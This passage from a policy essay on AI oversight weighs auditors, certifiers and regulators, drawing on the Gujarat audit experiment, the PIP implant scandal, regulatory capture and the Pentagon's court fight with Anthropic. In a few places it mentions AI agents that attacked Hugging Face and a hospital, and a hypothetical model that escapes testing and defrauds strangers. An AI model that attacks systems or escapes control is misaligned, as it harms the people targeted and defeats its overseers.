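METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that auditors can face this pressure without being paid a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. METR still contradicted OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked, so the free access evidently didn't secure its agreement. But few nonprofits could have paid for that work themselves, and OpenAI could have refused to help.

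### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification

Dean Ball's proposal to shield certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse would give auditors a much bigger role. The government would license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that joined would have to meet its body's heightened standard of care.

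Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. The victim of a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers should have similar protection. He also considers lawsuits a wasteful way to help victims, who receive only about half of what defendants pay. He prefers private bodies to a single regulator because they can try different methods and compete. This protection from liability would have exceptions. More than a year before the Hugging Face attack, Ball wrote that a developer should probably be liable if a model escaped during testing and began defrauding strangers.

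Developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, so competition could lead certifiers to offer easier tests as well as invent better ones. To guard against lax certification, Ball proposes that the government supervise certifiers, with the power to revoke the license of any that overlooks violations.

How well the threat of losing a license keeps a certifier honest depends on how often the government catches wrongful approvals. Suppose a certifier that fails a developer would lose $15 million in future fees because the developer would move to a rival. Suppose also that the certifier has a license worth $100 million, which it would lose if the government caught it approving an unsafe company. A certifier that cares only about money would then be honest only if the government caught more than 15 percent of wrongful approvals. There are so few frontier developers that losing one client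 could hurt a certifier badly, and the certifier would know this before it began the audit.

SB 813 began as a version of this bargain. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. The March 2025 draft gave developers civil immunity for harm from certified AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The legislature was wise to replace immunity with the wording "relevant to, but not conclusive of", because an injured person can still ask a jury to re-examine the evidence if a certifier is careless.

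### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires many of its most polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Until recently, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

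Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, rather than letting the plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

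Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were much more truthful under the new one, so the difference can't have come only from hiring more honest people.

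The plants also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically differ from one another, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This reduction matters more than the truthful reports because an audit is meant to change what the company does.

The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell whether the random assignment, the common pool or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. AI audits are also harder to check than chimney measurements. A second team could rerun an AI auditor's hacking test or inspect the logs to see whether a monitoring system was on, much as an engineer can measure a chimney again and compare the two numbers. But two honest teams could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model was safe to release. The Gujarat system would therefore do more to stop auditors from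 lying about AI than to improve their judgment.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. If only four groups can test a frontier model and two have worked closely with its developer, the state has only two left to draw from.

### The breast implant scandal

European regulators have relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. A company that wants to sell a breast implant hires a certifier to check how it designs and makes the product. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm.

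From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory regularly but announced its visits in advance, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and the paperwork. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. The company went out of business, and a court later convicted its founder of fraud.

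With PIP bankrupt, women sued the certifier, and courts reached different conclusions. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that a certifier's role is to protect patients and that it must act on evidence that a device may be unsafe. But the rules at the time did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could sue, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that year.

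French judges were stricter, pointing out that PIP's purchase records would have shown it buying far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The certifier had approved a set of procedures without checking whether the factory followed them. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reading a developer's safety framework and interviewing its safety team without checking what the company did during its tests. The European Union now requires certifiers to visit device makers unannounced at least once every five years, but California's auditor laws don't require unannounced visits.

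### Whether victims could sue an AI auditor

SB 813 and AB 1405 create no new right to sue an auditor, so an injured person would have to rely on judge-made law, which mostly protects auditors from claims by strangers who lose only money. In 1931, Judge Cardozo held that a lender who had relied on a careless audit couldn't sue the accountants for negligence. He feared that a single mistake could expose accountants to unlimited claims from strangers. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1992, when investors sued the auditor of a failed computer company.

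Courts are more willing to help people who suffer physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. She had relied on the seal, but a patient hurt by an escaped AI agent would probably never have heard of the audit. The patient would have to sue under the rule for carelessly performed services, where the developer's reliance on the audit can be enough.

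Even a successful lawsuit against an auditor might not pay victims much. A small nonprofit can't compensate the victims of a billion-dollar disaster, and if it risked bankruptcy over every honest mistake, it might stop auditing frontier models. A legislature could require auditors to carry insurance and could cap their liability for carelessness, but not for fraud. The cap would leave some victims without full compensation from the auditor, though they could still sue the developer.

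### Whom AI auditors answer to

The six questions about accountability give quite different answers for the three ways of organizing audits:

| Question | California's laws | Ball's proposal | The Gujarat system applied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An auditor the developer chose, if it wants an audit | A certifier the developer chose | An auditor the state assigned |
| Under what standard? | Recognized industry standards where they exist, and the auditor's own methods | The certifier's standard | The state's standard |
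| With what reasons given? | A signed report with supporting evidence | Whatever the license requires | Results that a second team can check |
| Before whom? | Mainly the developer; the state can investigate complaints about the auditor | The government body that licenses certifiers | The state |
| With what consequence? | Possible removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Possible loss of the license | Lower pay for inaccurate work |
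| Can the people affected start the process? | They can report misconduct, but have no right to see the audit | Only if the license allows it | Not in the original experiment |

Premise 3 of the relocation argument, that those who apply the rules don't answer to the public, is mostly true of auditors under California's present laws. A resident may complain about an auditor, but usually can't tell that an audit was bad. Auditors are more accountable in Illinois because developers there must publish the auditor's report with redactions, although they still choose the auditor.

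However, California's auditors haven't gained much power either. A developer can decline an audit, or commission one and ignore it, so the developer keeps nearly all the power to decide about a dangerous model. The argument that safety duties move unaccountable power to auditors will become stronger if the legislature makes audits compulsory, as the governor's experts want, and much stronger if a certificate also blocks lawsuits.

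Gujarat's results suggest that auditing can avoid this flaw, because the same auditors behaved very differently once the companies they examined stopped choosing and paying them. But the new system made auditors answer to a regulator, and people living near the factories still couldn't demand a second measurement. An AI law could go further by letting an outsider with evidence of a bad audit, such as a hospital that a developer's AI agents had attacked, ask the state to send another team. The state would have to explain any refusal in writing.

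## Government as the new holder of power

Having a regulator assign and pay the auditors, as in Gujarat, works only if the regulator wants the truth. Companies sometimes gain influence over the officials who are supposed to control them, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Officials can also use safety or security powers for other purposes, such as punishing a company they dislike. If either happened often and nobody could stop it, the officials who apply the rules would not answer to the public, and premise 3 of the relocation argument would be true of government.

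### Why companies might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. Suppose that each year a rule costs 100 million people a dollar each and gives ten companies $10 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend it, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over a dollar. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed most directly with railroads, and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

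*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than officials do. Policymakers who recognize their ignorance turn to the companies for advice. Ball adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that AI threatens the income of many other groups, including lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry. Lawyers worried about their jobs could press an AI agency to stop chatbots from giving legal advice, and call this a safety measure.

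### Proving capture

Some writers use the word "capture" very broadly. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) suggests that letting large AI firms significantly influence policy can itself count as capture. But companies influence most laws about their own industry, including good ones.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test for regulatory capture in a 2014 book. Anyone alleging capture must explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still better than none.

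California's SB 1047 meets only part of this test. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then gave it qualified support. Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Governor Newsom about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy". The industry's intentions are clear enough, but Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, and some academic researchers also opposed the bill. The main dispute was also over whether the bill served the public interest.

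New York's RAISE Act is a more plausible example of capture. The public has an interest in early warnings, industry groups lobbied against the bill, and the amended version requires fewer incident reports. But Governor Hochul wanted to match California's law, which is a legitimate reason for the change. The public record doesn't prove capture, though someone with access to her office's emails might be able to.

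AI companies are also divided over safety law, and Stigler's theory works best when an industry is united. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

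Lobbying can also fail. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. The AI Act put duties on the model makers anyway.

### Whether weak rules are as bad as none

The AI Now Institute warns that weak regulation can be as harmful as no regulation, because it makes the industry's conduct look legitimate and lets business continue as usual. Its example is a federal law that requires basic disclosures and stops states from demanding more. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, such a law would be strong capture.

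The example is persuasive because if Congress required developers to publish safety frameworks and canceled Illinois's audits, the public would lose a real protection and gain something three states already require. The argument is much less persuasive against a weak law that doesn't block other laws. SB 53's fines are tiny, but it protects some whistleblowers and bans false statements about catastrophic risk. It also didn't stop California's legislators from passing two laws on AI auditors a year later.

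A company's support for a law is a good reason to check who benefits from it, but it doesn't settle whether the public does. Critics sometimes treat such support, like Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, as evidence that the law is weak. But if opposing SB 1047 shows that companies are trying to capture the government, and supporting SB 53 shows that they have succeeded, then nothing a company does could count against the claim of capture. A company can also profit from a good law. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support limits on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because it was ahead in developing substitutes. The limits helped DuPont and protected the ozone layer.

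### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the clearest case of officials using a security power against an AI developer, they wanted the company to drop safety limits it was trying to keep.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. The terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a human decision. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous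 warfare, and that existing law wasn't written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused in a public statement on February 26.

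The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on non-military work. The formal determination is dated March 3. On March 4, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

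The Pentagon used two statutes, which send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
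| Which court decided | A federal trial court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |

### Why the courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, the Pentagon said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also warned of hidden backdoors, but the government offered no evidence of any, and Anthropic showed that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

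Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps Congress required. He told six congressional committees that no milder measure would work, but didn't discuss any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but it used one by the official negotiating the contract. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any AI supplier it liked.

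The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reached a different result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority thought this was enough to make the Pentagon doubt that Claude would work when needed. It read "manipulate" to cover openly building in restrictions for good reasons, so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

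Because the definitions differ, both courts could be right about the statutes. But they disagreed about why the government acted. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it noted that the department had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. Lin thought the continued negotiations supported Anthropic's case, because officials who feared sabotage would not have been close to signing a contract.

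Lin's account fits the facts better. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth would forbid a company that makes army boots from using it for its accounting. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation, which makes its conclusion easier to understand.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The law firm writing in National Law Review shares her concern and says the ruling might cover any software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying.

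On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. Until the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

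### What each side can take from the dispute

The Pentagon's defenders make a democratic argument. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the military does. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But the Pentagon could have acted on that argument by switching suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

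Supporters of the relocation argument can point out that officials with a broad power used it to punish a developer for being too cautious. An agency that licenses frontier models might do the same. It could approve a reckless company that supports the president and find safety problems at a careful one that criticizes him.

But the Pentagon didn't get this power from an AI safety law. Congress passed both statutes to protect military and government computer systems from sabotage, and Hegseth could have used them even if no safety duty existed. Rejecting such duties would therefore leave this danger in place. Anthropic also made the government publish its reasons and defend them before two courts, which nobody could make Anthropic do when it decided who would get Mythos.

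The dispute also shows why precise wording matters in safety laws. The Pentagon lost under the statute that required an adversary to be involved and won under the one that covered any person who might "manipulate" a product. A law that let an agency block "unsafe" models without defining that word would give officials even more discretion.

### Reasons, judges and the power to dismiss

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To pass this test, the agency must consider the important parts of the problem and give an explanation that fits the evidence. In 1983 the Supreme Court used this rule against the Reagan administration, which had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly explaining why. An AI agency that rejected a model as dangerous would have to explain how the evidence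 supported that judgment.

The act has large gaps, though. It doesn't apply to the president, and Congress has exempted most decisions about export controls. If the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's models in June, the company might have had trouble challenging the decision in court. Judges also tend to defer on national security. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, it weighed military needs during a conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

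Courts now defer less to federal agencies on what statutes mean. For forty years, if a federal law was unclear, judges usually accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, unless Congress has given the agency that job. The case concerned a rule that made herring boats pay for the monitors who checked their catch, although the statute didn't clearly allow it. A federal agency that made AI developers pay for on-site inspectors would likewise need clear permission from Congress.

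The Supreme Court has also limited agencies' use of in-house judges to decide complaints, as Accounting Today notes. An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer might have to persuade a jury. These rulings reduce what officials can do on their own, but they give more power to interpret statutes to federal judges, who are unelected and serve for life. But judges must publish their reasoning, and Congress can override their reading of a statute by amending it.

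The president's control over agencies has grown. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect them from such dismissals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection too. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

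The majority reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president. This makes commissioners more accountable in one sense, because voters can punish a president for what they do. It also makes it easier to use the commission for political ends. The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the president, who has publicly attacked Anthropic, can now dismiss any commissioner who handles either investigation in a way he dislikes. Voters also choose a president based on the economy, immigration and much else, so an election result is very weak evidence of what they think about an agency's treatment of one AI developer.

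Congress could still make this power harder to use for political ends. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a simple majority. If an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to block a model, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. But four votes might be hard to get in an emergency, and a president could keep the commission from acting by leaving seats empty.

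*Slaughter* has no effect on state officials. California's attorney general is elected separately from the governor, who can't dismiss him.

### The European Commission

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It investigates, decides whether a company has broken the rules and sets the fine. Many people would worry about an American agency with all those powers, and European voters don't elect the commissioners.

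The Commission still answers to several other institutions. National governments nominate its members, and the European Parliament must approve them as a group. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. It has never done so, but in 1999 the Commission resigned over a report on fraud and mismanagement when it seemed likely to lose such a vote. The Parliament couldn't realistically dismiss the Commission over one badly handled AI case, because it would have to remove every commissioner, including those responsible for unrelated areas such as farming and fisheries.

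The courts are a more practical check. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes on a developer. Before imposing one, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond, and it must give reasons for its decision. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model have a right to complain to the Commission that the model's maker broke the rules, but the act gives ordinary residents no equivalent right.

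Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, so no European leader can order them to spare a favored company. But the Commission also negotiates trade for the EU, and most of the leading non-Chinese developers it regulates are American. The AI Now Institute described growing pressure in 2025 to soften Europe's digital rules in practice without changing their wording, and noted that the same rules gave Europe leverage in its trade dispute with the United States. The Commission could treat OpenAI leniently to avoid a tariff on European cars, or fine it in retaliation for one. A company could challenge the fine in court, but leniency would be hard for anyone to challenge.

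### Officials who do too little

American law has a similar imbalance. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had acted against it, but if an agency decides not to act against a developer, the people at risk usually have no case. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

One useful exception is that anyone can petition a federal agency to make a rule, and a court can review a refusal. In 1999 a group of environmental organizations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it had to give reasons based on the statute. The agency issued its first rules more than ten years after the petition. Petitions would be far too slow for AI unless Congress set deadlines for agencies to reply.

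Premise 3 is therefore too sweeping when applied to officials. They answer to courts, legislatures and voters in ways that developers don't, and the Pentagon had to defend itself even on a matter of national security. The premise is closest to the truth when officials rely on security powers or quietly decide to do nothing. Inaction is the more serious problem for safety duties, because a developer that thinks an agency is too strict can afford good lawyers, while a hospital patient who would object to leniency may not know that the agency made a decision.
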